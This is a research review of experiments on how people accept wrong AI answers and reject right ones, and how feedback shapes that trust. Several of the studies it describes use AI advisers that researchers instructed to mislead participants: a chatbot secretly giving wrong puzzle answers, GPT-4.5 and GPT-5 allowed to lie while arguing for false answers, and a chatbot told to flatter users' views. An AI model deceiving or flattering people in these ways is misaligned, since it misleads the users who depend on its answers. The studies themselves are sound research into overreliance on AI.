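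The fall of roughly 8% in Wikipedia's human page views is just as hard to interpret. Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* notes that the Wikimedia Foundation reported the fall in October 2025, after comparing months in 2025 with the same months in 2024. The Foundation thinks AI and social media have both drawn readers away, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*. That explanation fits the timing, but page views alone can't show where the missing readers went.

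The size of the measured fall also depends on how well the Foundation separates human views from bot views. Around May 2025, it noticed unusually high traffic that seemed human, and found that much of it came from bots built to avoid detection. It then improved its detection system and reclassified the traffic from March to August. Pew reports more than 88 billion bot views in 2025, and an average of about 508 million human views a day over the past decade, or about 185 billion a year. Counting a tenth of the bot views as human would add almost 5% to a typical year's human total. If undetected bots had inflated the 2024 figures, the real fall in readership would be smaller than 8%.

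These figures don't show that people stopped trusting Wikipedia. On 10 September 2025, the day the American activist Charlie Kirk was killed, his Wikipedia article received nearly 15 million views, the most for any article in a single day in the site's 25 years. One event is weak evidence about trust in general, but it shows that many people still turned to Wikipedia for urgent news in a year when its overall readership fell.

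Some people who no longer visit Wikipedia may still be reading its facts in Google's AI summaries. In Pew's 2025 study, Wikipedia was among the three sites these summaries cited most often, and it made up a somewhat larger share of their links than of ordinary search results. A person who reads a summary without clicking may be relying on Wikipedia as much as before, but doesn't see the article's references, warning notices or any corrections editors have made since Google wrote the summary.

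## Experiments on accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

In experiments, researchers know which AI answers are right, so they can measure how often people accept wrong ones. Browsing records can't show this, because people may leave an answer unchecked without believing it. Most of these experiments last a single session, so people have little chance to learn how reliable the AI is and have to judge each answer mainly by how plausible it seems.

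### Medical answers that sound right

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether laypeople can spot poor medical advice. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply to patients, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them.

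| Written by | Readers who called the answer valid | Trustworthiness, out of 5 | Would follow the advice, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers accepted 95% of the good AI answers and 87% of the poor ones, a difference of only 8 percentage points. They rated the poor AI answers about the same as the doctors' replies, which they found harder to understand.

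The participants may have been less gullible than these figures suggest, because "low accuracy" did not always mean wrong. An answer went into the low group even if three physicians said it was "maybe" accurate and the fourth said "yes". The physicians also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers, which probably made them harsher. When Shekar and colleagues asked physicians to rate answers from AI and from doctors, those who knew the source scored the AI's well below the doctors', while those who didn't know found no significant difference in accuracy.

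The participants were also imagining that they were the patient, and someone who is really ill might check more carefully. Since they didn't know the source, their ratings measure trust in the text more than trust in AI. In another experiment with 100 people, telling them that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI made little difference overall, although they found good AI answers more trustworthy when these were labelled as a doctor's.

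### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured what people did with wrong answers instead of asking what they would do. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

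In the first experiment, 359 people attempted seven puzzles in a laboratory. 121 of them worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. About half of its answers were wrong.

People opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so their discrimination was 13 points. Those with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone.

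The 80% overstates how often the chatbot misled people. It gave the same wrong answers that people tend to come up with themselves, and those who worked alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Some people who "followed" a wrong answer would have given it anyway. A better measure of the harm is how much the chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy, counting all the puzzles, including those on which people never opened it:

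| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot with the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot with the wrong answer | 31.5% |

### Whether people gained or lost overall

In this experiment, a right answer from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 14.3. The chatbot gave equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, 5.5 points more than those who worked alone. The margin of error is at least four points either way, but the chatbot probably helped a little overall.

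If a share *e* of the chatbot's answers is wrong, the overall gain in percentage points is

25.2(1 − *e*) − 14.3*e*

This is zero when *e* = 25.2 / 39.5, or about 64%. Given the uncertainty in the measured accuracy, the true break-even point is between about 54% and 74%. The range should be slightly wider because each person solved several puzzles.

The calculation assumes that people would treat the chatbot the same way whatever its error rate. This is more plausible in one short session than over months of use, when they might notice that it was often wrong. The calculation also assumes that the errors are equally convincing and equally harmful. A wrong answer to a puzzle does no harm, but one wrong answer about a medicine could do more harm than many right answers do good.

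The break-even point is high mainly because people were bad at the puzzles. Someone who adopts a source's answers on a random selection of questions, without judging them, gains only if the source is right more often than they are, so the break-even error rate is their own error rate. For the people in this experiment, that would have been about 54%. The actual break-even point was higher, either because people rejected more of the wrong answers than the right ones or because they tended to open the chatbot when they would otherwise have made a mistake. Someone who is right 90% of the time without help would lose by adopting answers this way from any source that is wrong more than 10% of the time.

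### What pay, feedback and time pressure changed

Shaw and Nave repeated the experiment online with 450 people. They offered about half of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told this half immediately whether each answer was correct. Everyone did one randomly chosen puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Right answer from chatbot | Wrong answer from chatbot | Gain if half its answers are wrong | Break-even error rate |
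|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | +7.2 points | 69% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | −1.0 points | 47% |

Pay and feedback made people much more selective. When they consulted the chatbot, they followed 92% of its right answers but still followed 58% of its wrong ones. That gap was about 34 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the other group.

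They also got no clear benefit from the chatbot, even though they chose between its answers more carefully. Their accuracy without it was 64%, so its right answers helped them less and its wrong answers hurt them more. The break-even rates are uncertain by about 20 points either way because the figures without the chatbot come from one puzzle per person. The same people got both pay and feedback, so it's unclear which mattered more. Feedback may have worked partly by letting people learn from their mistakes over the seven puzzles.

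In another experiment with 485 people, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33% without the chatbot and from 52% to 39% with it. The drop was about the same in both cases, and there was no reliable sign that the time limit made people less selective about the chatbot's advice.

### Who accepts the most wrong answers

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and each standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds by about 3.5. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have led them to rate it more highly. People who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, followed fewer wrong answers. In the experiment on time pressure, scores on the same test didn't predict how often people followed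 the chatbot, but that measure combined right and wrong answers. High scorers could have followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, leaving their overall rate about the same as everyone else's.

Professional expertise seems to help, but it does not fully protect against these errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

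| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The first ten suggestions gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, so the experiment did not quite test a first encounter. The inexperienced and very experienced radiologists did about equally well when the suggestion was right, and skill mattered mostly when it was wrong. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often. It describes a simulated diagnosis experiment in which wrong advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were with no advice.

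Training doctors to use AI doesn't prevent overreliance either. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research.

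The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given faulty advice. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the faulty-advice group. These averages seem to include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the faulty-advice group was correct in only about 62% of the three cases with planted errors, nearly 29 points below the other group's average.

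The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone or at what error rate the advice would have stopped helping. It does show that they remained vulnerable to wrong advice after a course on evaluating AI critically, but without an untrained group for comparison, it can't show how much the course helped.

### When people do worse than the AI alone

People can also get more answers wrong by ignoring a source that is usually right. If the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment had been wrong only 10% of the time, someone who always copied it would have solved 90% of the puzzles. People who behaved as the participants did would have solved about 67%, mostly because they did not open the chatbot for nearly half of the puzzles. Copying every answer would have been better at any error rate below about 48%. Whether the same behaviour amounts to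 too much or too little reliance therefore depends on how often the source is wrong.

A larger experiment found a similar gap with medical problems. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of patients and asked which conditions might be responsible and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had to consult one of three LLMs, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

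When the researchers gave the LLMs the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

The conversations help to explain where the right answers got lost:

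| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| LLM alone, with the full description | 95% |
| LLM in conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | less than 34.5% |

Part of the loss happened before the models answered. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant left important information out of the first message. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a dangerous brain bleed in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

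The rest of the loss came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. At least half of the participants in that position failed to include one in their final answer. Their main problem seems to have been difficulty telling relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones, rather than distrust of good advice. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 39% were relevant, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Trusting the models more would not have helped them decide which suggestion to keep.

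Doctors using an AI have also done worse than the AI working alone. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with an LLM scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without one scored 74%. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a more recent trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. Those with an LLM scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%, but the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

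Training might explain why the doctors in Pakistan gained so much more. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, another study of doctors, mentions training as a possible reason for stronger results in recent work. But the doctors in Pakistan scored far lower without AI, so they had more room to improve. Neither trial compared trained doctors with untrained ones.

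The gap between doctors using the AI and the AI alone doesn't prove that the doctors rejected right answers. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of earlier experiments showed that such a gap can also come from following the AI on the wrong cases. The doctors may also have asked the AI about only part of a case. Written cases contain all the information a model needs, whereas in a clinic someone has to examine the patient and decide what matters. An AI's score on written cases therefore doesn't show that doctors should defer to it in practice.

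### Political research with a chatbot or a search engine

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found no sign that chatbots left people misinformed about politics, even though that might be expected if people accept most wrong answers. In their experiment, 1,147 people in the UK rated how far they agreed with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19, half of them true and half false. Participants then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated all the statements again.

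On the topics they researched, people came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. The improvement was about the same with a chatbot as with a search engine, though chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes instead of 20. In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, instructing the chatbot to flatter users' existing beliefs or to argue for one side made no detectable difference to the result.

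The finding that chatbots and search worked about equally well is imprecise. On the scale of Luettgau and colleagues' statistical model, researching a topic improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as negligible, but the interval also includes larger ones. Chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective.

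Still, people can learn a lot from a source while believing all its mistakes. Suppose someone knows the answers to 50 out of 100 questions and then asks a chatbot that gets 95 right. If they believe everything it tells them, their score rises by 45, to 95, even though they accept all five wrong answers. The average improvement in knowledge would not reveal those five mistakes.

Comparing chatbots with search also hides mistakes common to both, because an experiment will show no difference if the two mislead people equally often. Searching can mislead people too, as Aslett and colleagues found when they asked people to check false news stories online.

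The statements in the UK experiment may also have suited chatbots, because they were about major political issues, on which plenty has been published. De la Fuente and colleagues found that chatbots make more mistakes about how to vote. Someone who used one to research immigration policy could have become better informed about the 16 statements but also picked up a wrong voter registration deadline, and the experiment would have measured only the improvement.

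## Experiments on repeated use with and without feedback

Shaw and Nave's participants chose more carefully between a chatbot's answers when they got both pay and feedback, but the experiment could not show which of the two mattered. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that did not pay participants for accuracy. The experiments varied how reliable an AI adviser was and whether participants learned the right answer after using its advice (ground-truth feedback).

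### Five conversations with an AI adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. Intuition misleads people on many of these questions. For example, participants had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. It falls, but only 19% of the students who tried the question beforehand got it right.

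Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The researchers told the adviser to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it disagreed with the participant's original answer, whether or not that answer was right.

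Jones and colleagues measured how many people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, so the researchers estimated how often this would happen by chance:

chance of switching = (1 − *c*) / 2

Here *c* is the person's original confidence, from 0 to 1. The probability of switching by chance falls from one half for someone with no idea to zero for someone who is certain. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt very unsure about. Average confidence was a little over 20%, so about 40% of people should have switched by chance.

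### What changed when people saw the right answers

In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the right answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, another 128 students had the same kinds of conversation but never saw the right answers. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer to the last question.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
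| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

People followed the always-right adviser much more often than the always-wrong one when they got feedback, but the adviser's record made no difference when they didn't. Even with feedback, 61% of people followed an adviser that had just been wrong all four times, more than the 40% expected by chance.

These two experiments leave some doubt about the effect of feedback. The researchers ran them at different times, so the students may have differed. A difference is also hard to detect when about 90% of people follow every adviser.

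Experiment 3 dealt with both problems. Jones and colleagues randomly chose which of its 420 students got feedback. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, and only about 3% of students would be expected to switch by chance. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line hint from an "LLM Assistant" naming an answer.

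| | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Again, the adviser's record mattered only when people got feedback. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser came out 10 points ahead, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a true advantage of roughly 10 points for the always-right adviser, but that would still be far smaller than the 46-point gap with feedback.

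The 67% of participants who abandoned a right answer they were 95% sure of had some reason to do so. Feedback had shown them that two of their other confident answers were wrong and that the adviser had been right every time. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The adviser's first mistake misled so many participants because their trust matched its record of correct answers.

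### Whether trust is earned or only lost

Jones and colleagues concluded that trust in the AI adviser starts high and is mostly lost rather than gained. They had expected people to distrust it at first and rely on it more once it had proved itself. In Experiment 2, people who never learned whether the adviser was right followed it about as often as people in Experiment 1 who had seen it get everything right. In Experiment 1, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 56% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question, but only 35% on the fourth.

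Experiment 3 fits this conclusion less well. In conversations, feedback lowered reliance on the always-wrong adviser from 48% to 21%, but it also raised reliance on the always-right one from 38% to 67%. People seem to have trusted that adviser more because of its record. They had also learned from feedback that their own confident answers could be wrong, which may explain part of the rise.

The difference probably comes from how much people thought they knew. When they were nearly guessing, about nine in ten followed the AI before they had any evidence about it, so their reliance could hardly rise. Fewer followed it at first when they felt sure of their own answer, and a good record could persuade some of the others. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so high initial reliance may be more common in everyday use.

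### AI advisers compared with human ones

In Experiment 4, 263 American adults received advice from either OpenAI's newer GPT-5 model or another participant. GPT-5 and the human advisers got the same instructions to argue for a set answer, and recipients were not told whether their adviser was human or AI. All recipients saw the correct answers afterwards.

Over all five questions, people's final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including cases where they had agreed with the adviser from the start. The gap was wider when people disagreed with the adviser on the first question, before either adviser had a record. They then switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time.

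A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, 90% of people followed an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

People may not have given the human advisers credit for being right because of their explanations. The advisers were ordinary participants, and on 48% of questions they had to argue against their own answer. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. People thought the always-right humans and the always-right AI had made errors about equally often, but they rated the AI as more reliable, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.3 for the humans.

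This comparison doesn't show that people trust AI because it is AI. Of those advised by a human, 53% thought they were talking to an AI, and this belief made no clear difference to whether they followed the advice. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used far more mathematics. A physics teacher might have done as well as the AI, or better.

### Distrusting an adviser and following it anyway

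After the last conversation, participants in Experiment 1 rated how likely they would be to follow their adviser's advice in a real situation. People whose adviser had always been wrong gave it 2.5 out of 7, while those whose adviser had always been right gave it 4.1. Yet 61% of the people with the always-wrong adviser had adopted its answer in that last conversation.

Some of them may have had little to lose by following the adviser. They had almost no confidence in their own answer to the last question, so if they thought the adviser was right about half the time, following it was no worse than guessing. But they had evidence that it was right much less often than that. When a question has only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can choose the other answer, which in this experiment would have meant keeping your own.

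In Experiment 2, people rated how often their adviser had said something incorrect. Even without feedback, they rated the always-wrong adviser higher for errors (4.0 out of 7) than the always-right one (3.0), but they followed both equally often. This is only weak evidence that they had noticed something wrong without acting on it, because the corresponding ratings in Experiment 3 showed this difference only when people got feedback.

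People were also poor at telling why an adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, participants whose adviser was always wrong rated honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) about as likely an explanation as instructions to mislead them (5.9), which was the true one. Someone who mistakes deliberate deception for error might keep using the source for other questions, expecting its mistakes to be random.

### When true claims were more persuasive than false ones

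People could learn about an adviser without feedback by noticing that its arguments for false claims don't hold up. To test whether true claims were more persuasive, Jones and colleagues combined 677 cases from all four experiments in which a participant disagreed with an AI. They used only the first and last questions, where the truth of the AI's claim did not depend on the AI's record.

The AI's advantage when arguing for a true claim rather than a false one depended on how confident people were beforehand. In the researchers' statistical model, the advantage was only about 1 percentage point if people were 50% sure of their own answer, but about 17 points if they were 90% sure. Most of this increase came from people who had been right to begin with. The AI could talk 82% of them out of the right answer if they were 50% sure, but 60% if they were 90% sure.

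The one-line hints gave true answers no advantage even among confident people, so the advantage seems to come from hearing the arguments. Part of it may come from the AI giving up on arguing for false answers. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. GPT-4.5 was supposed to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, when the right answer is day 9, but it abandoned that position in 54% of conversations. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, although the researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then.

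On the first four questions in Experiment 3, when the AI disagreed with students who got no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Many of them had therefore rejected false claims from the always-wrong AI, yet they were no less likely to follow it on the last question. The formula for perceived reliability earlier in this report assumes that people count every error they notice against the source. These students may have kept their own answers without deciding that the AI was wrong.

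### How far these results apply to ordinary chatbots

When an ordinary chatbot makes a mistake, it isn't deliberately defending a false answer, and it may back down as soon as the user objects or give a different answer the next time. GPT-4.5 had instructions not to back down, which probably made its errors more persuasive. But Jones and colleagues point out that an AI might be more convincing when it errs by accident or can choose its own position.

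The first three experiments tested psychology students at one American university, who had no financial reason to get the answers right. In Experiment 4, older adults also learned from feedback, but the experiment had no group without feedback. Nobody has shown that the rest of the result holds outside the student sample. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, so other researchers can't repeat the first three experiments exactly. The effect of an adviser's record appeared again with GPT-5, which suggests that it was not specific to GPT-4.5.

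Five short conversations are also very different from months of use, and the advisers' records were unusually extreme, since no popular chatbot is wrong about everything. If people get feedback on four answers from a source that is right 80% of the time, about 41% of them will see no errors, compared with 81% of people using a source that is right 95% of the time. Feedback can help people tell such sources apart, but they need it on far more than four answers.

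### Learning about human advisers without feedback

Earlier experiments found that people could learn how good an adviser was without being told the right answers. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked participants to guess the years of historical events and gave them advice as a year and a range. Jones and colleagues explain that this format could have helped participants judge the advisers. An adviser whose range runs from 1100 to 2020 clearly doesn't know the answer, and one who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is obviously wrong. A guess of 1778 may fit something the participant half remembers. Questions with two options give fewer such clues, because no answer can be wildly wrong or nearly right.

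Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinions, and that advisers' reputations formed quickly and seemed easier to lose than to gain. So trust in AI is not unique in being easier to lose than to gain.

People can also learn how accurate an adviser is from how often it agrees with them, as long as it doesn't share their mistakes. Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with another 46 people, using advisers whose errors were independent of theirs. More accurate advisers influenced people more, even among the half who got no feedback on individual answers. That group also tended to rate the more accurate advisers as more competent, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

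These participants would have agreed with an adviser who was right 80% of the time only about 8 percentage points more often than with one who was right 60% of the time. A gap that small is hard to notice, but they heard from each adviser about 100 times, whereas the students who talked to GPT-4.5 had only four conversations before the last question.

Jones and colleagues also kept students from using agreement to judge an adviser's accuracy. Every adviser, however accurate, agreed with the student on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two. The experiments therefore show only that people didn't learn about the AI from a few conversations in which its arguments were almost the only evidence. People may still be able to learn about an AI without feedback under other conditions.

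When they can, people seem to judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who had no information about a model's performance relied on it more when it agreed with them more often on questions they felt confident about. This works if people are usually right when they feel confident. It would have worked badly on the questions about canoes and sourdough, where almost half of the confident answers were wrong.

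### What people learn from longer feedback

People using a real chatbot have to learn which of its answers to accept, which is harder than learning to reject an adviser that is always wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people who judged 50 answers from an AI that was right half the time. Each answer named the colour with the most dots in a short animation and came with a confidence score. The colours were equally common, so people could judge an answer only by its score. They found out immediately whether each judgement was correct.

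| Group with straightforward scores | First ten answers | Last ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted when the AI was right | 72% | 90% |
| Accepted when the AI was wrong | 48% | 18% |
| Discrimination | 24 points | 72 points |

People also learned to correct for an AI whose confidence scores were all too high or too low. They had more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% of people still judged at most 60% of the last 20 answers correctly. The conditions were close to a best case for learning, because someone who used the scores perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and real chatbots rarely provide such a good clue.

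People may adjust their beliefs slowly even when feedback is clear. For *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people ten questions each on grammar, travel planning and the contents of pictures. After every answer, people learned whether the AI was right and estimated its future accuracy. The researchers compared these estimates with a Bayesian formula:

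estimate = (*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Here *p* is the person's starting estimate, *S* is the number of past answers that estimate counts as, and *c* and *f* are the numbers of right and wrong answers seen since. If someone starts at 70% and *S* is 10, one wrong answer should lower the estimate to 64% and one right answer should raise it to 73%. On average, people moved about half as far as the formula required.

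That average combines two different responses. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas et al., 2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67% of the reported estimates hadn't changed. The rest moved about as far as the formula required. Some people may have ignored the feedback, but others may not have bothered to report a small change. Someone who still believes the AI is right 70% of the time after nine answers should raise that estimate by only 1.5 points if the tenth is also right. The paper also found that people were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome surprised them more, which fits both explanations.

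### Which everyday questions give feedback

Outside experiments, no one tells users the right answer after each conversation. Jones and colleagues describe several ways everyday feedback falls short. The table also includes some questions that do give a clear result.

| Kind of question | What the user usually finds out |
|---|---|
| Whether a piece of code runs, when a train leaves | A clear result, often within minutes or hours |
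| Investments, diet, careers | A result after months or years |
| Job applications, business decisions | A result that also depends on many other things |
| History, relationships, politics | Often nothing decisive |

Clear results can mislead too. Code that runs may still give a wrong answer in a case nobody has tried. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice for a cold will usually get better, but they would probably have recovered anyway, so useless advice can appear to work.

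Whether people learn that an answer was right or wrong also depends on how they act on it. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a shop is open, they will find the door locked, but if it wrongly tells them that the shop is closed, they will probably stay at home and never discover the mistake. Similarly, a person who rejects a right answer may never learn that it would have helped.

Most of what users learn about a chatbot's accuracy therefore comes from questions with quick, clear results, and they may apply it to other subjects. Biswas and colleagues found that people carried over part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy when they moved to a new kind of task. For every 10 points higher the estimate was at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. At that rate, a programmer whose estimate rises from 70% to 90% because the chatbot's code works would start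 6 to 8 points higher when she asks it about history. In the experiment, feedback on the next ten questions could correct a wrong starting estimate, but the programmer may never find out whether the chatbot's account of a war was right.

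## Experiments on which errors people notice and which reduce trust

Two sources that are wrong equally often can lose different amounts of trust, because people notice some kinds of error more than others and draw different conclusions from the ones they notice. Most experiments tell people which answers were wrong, so they measure how people react to an error, not whether they would have spotted it themselves.

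### Trust in algorithms before and after they err

Psychologists first studied these reactions with simple statistical models. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported five studies in which they asked people to forecast real outcomes, such as how successful past business students had been. In the first study, 361 people saw the results of 15 of their own forecasts, 15 of a statistical model's, both sets or neither. They then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

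In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model beat the human forecasters. People who had seen the model make forecasts were still less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers call this algorithm aversion. They attribute it to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. For example, drivers may stop using a satnav that chose a bad route, though they usually forgive themselves for the same choice.

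Many later papers cited this work as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found nearly the opposite. They had 202 people guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds) and let them revise their guesses. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, while those who thought it came from other people moved 30%.

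The two findings are compatible because the people guessing weights had not seen the algorithm make any errors. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen errors either, also chose the algorithm more often than the human. People seem to start with high expectations of algorithms and lower them when they see mistakes. Initial preferences vary, though. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about evenly in a simple choice between a human and an algorithm, and *Do people like algorithms?* found that giving people brief information did not change the preference of at least a third of them.

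Even the people who moved 45% of the way towards the advice moved too little. People were guessing the weight of a person in a photograph, who weighed 164 pounds, and the advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses. A common rule is to move halfway towards one random person's guess, and an average of hundreds deserves more weight than that. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security experts relied on algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

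Dietvorst's participants had to commit to one forecaster for all ten students, which may have made them more cautious. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. Chatbot users can always edit or ignore an answer, so they have less reason to give up on a chatbot after one mistake.

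### Why an easy mistake looks worse than a hard one

Chatbots can make mistakes that look absurd. ChatGPT passed a business school course but miscounted the "r"s in "strawberry". Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge such mistakes much as they would judge a person's.

Their model has two parts. The first is a theory of ability, in which each person has a single level of ability in a subject. Able people rarely fail easy questions, so failing one is strong evidence of low ability, while failing a hard question is much weaker evidence. Getting a hard question right is more informative than getting an easy one right. The invented numbers below illustrate this for someone who is initially equally likely to be able or less able.

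| Result | Chance if able | Chance if less able | Chance that the person is able, given the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy question | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Fails a hard question | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| Solves an easy question | 99% | 80% | 55% |
| Solves a hard question | 60% | 20% | 75% |

The second part is what Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. People don't know exactly how hard a question is for an AI, so they partly substitute how hard it is for humans:

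perceived difficulty for AI = *λ* × difficulty for humans + (1 − *λ*) × difficulty for AI

Here *λ* is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. At 1, people judge the AI's mistakes exactly as the table describes.

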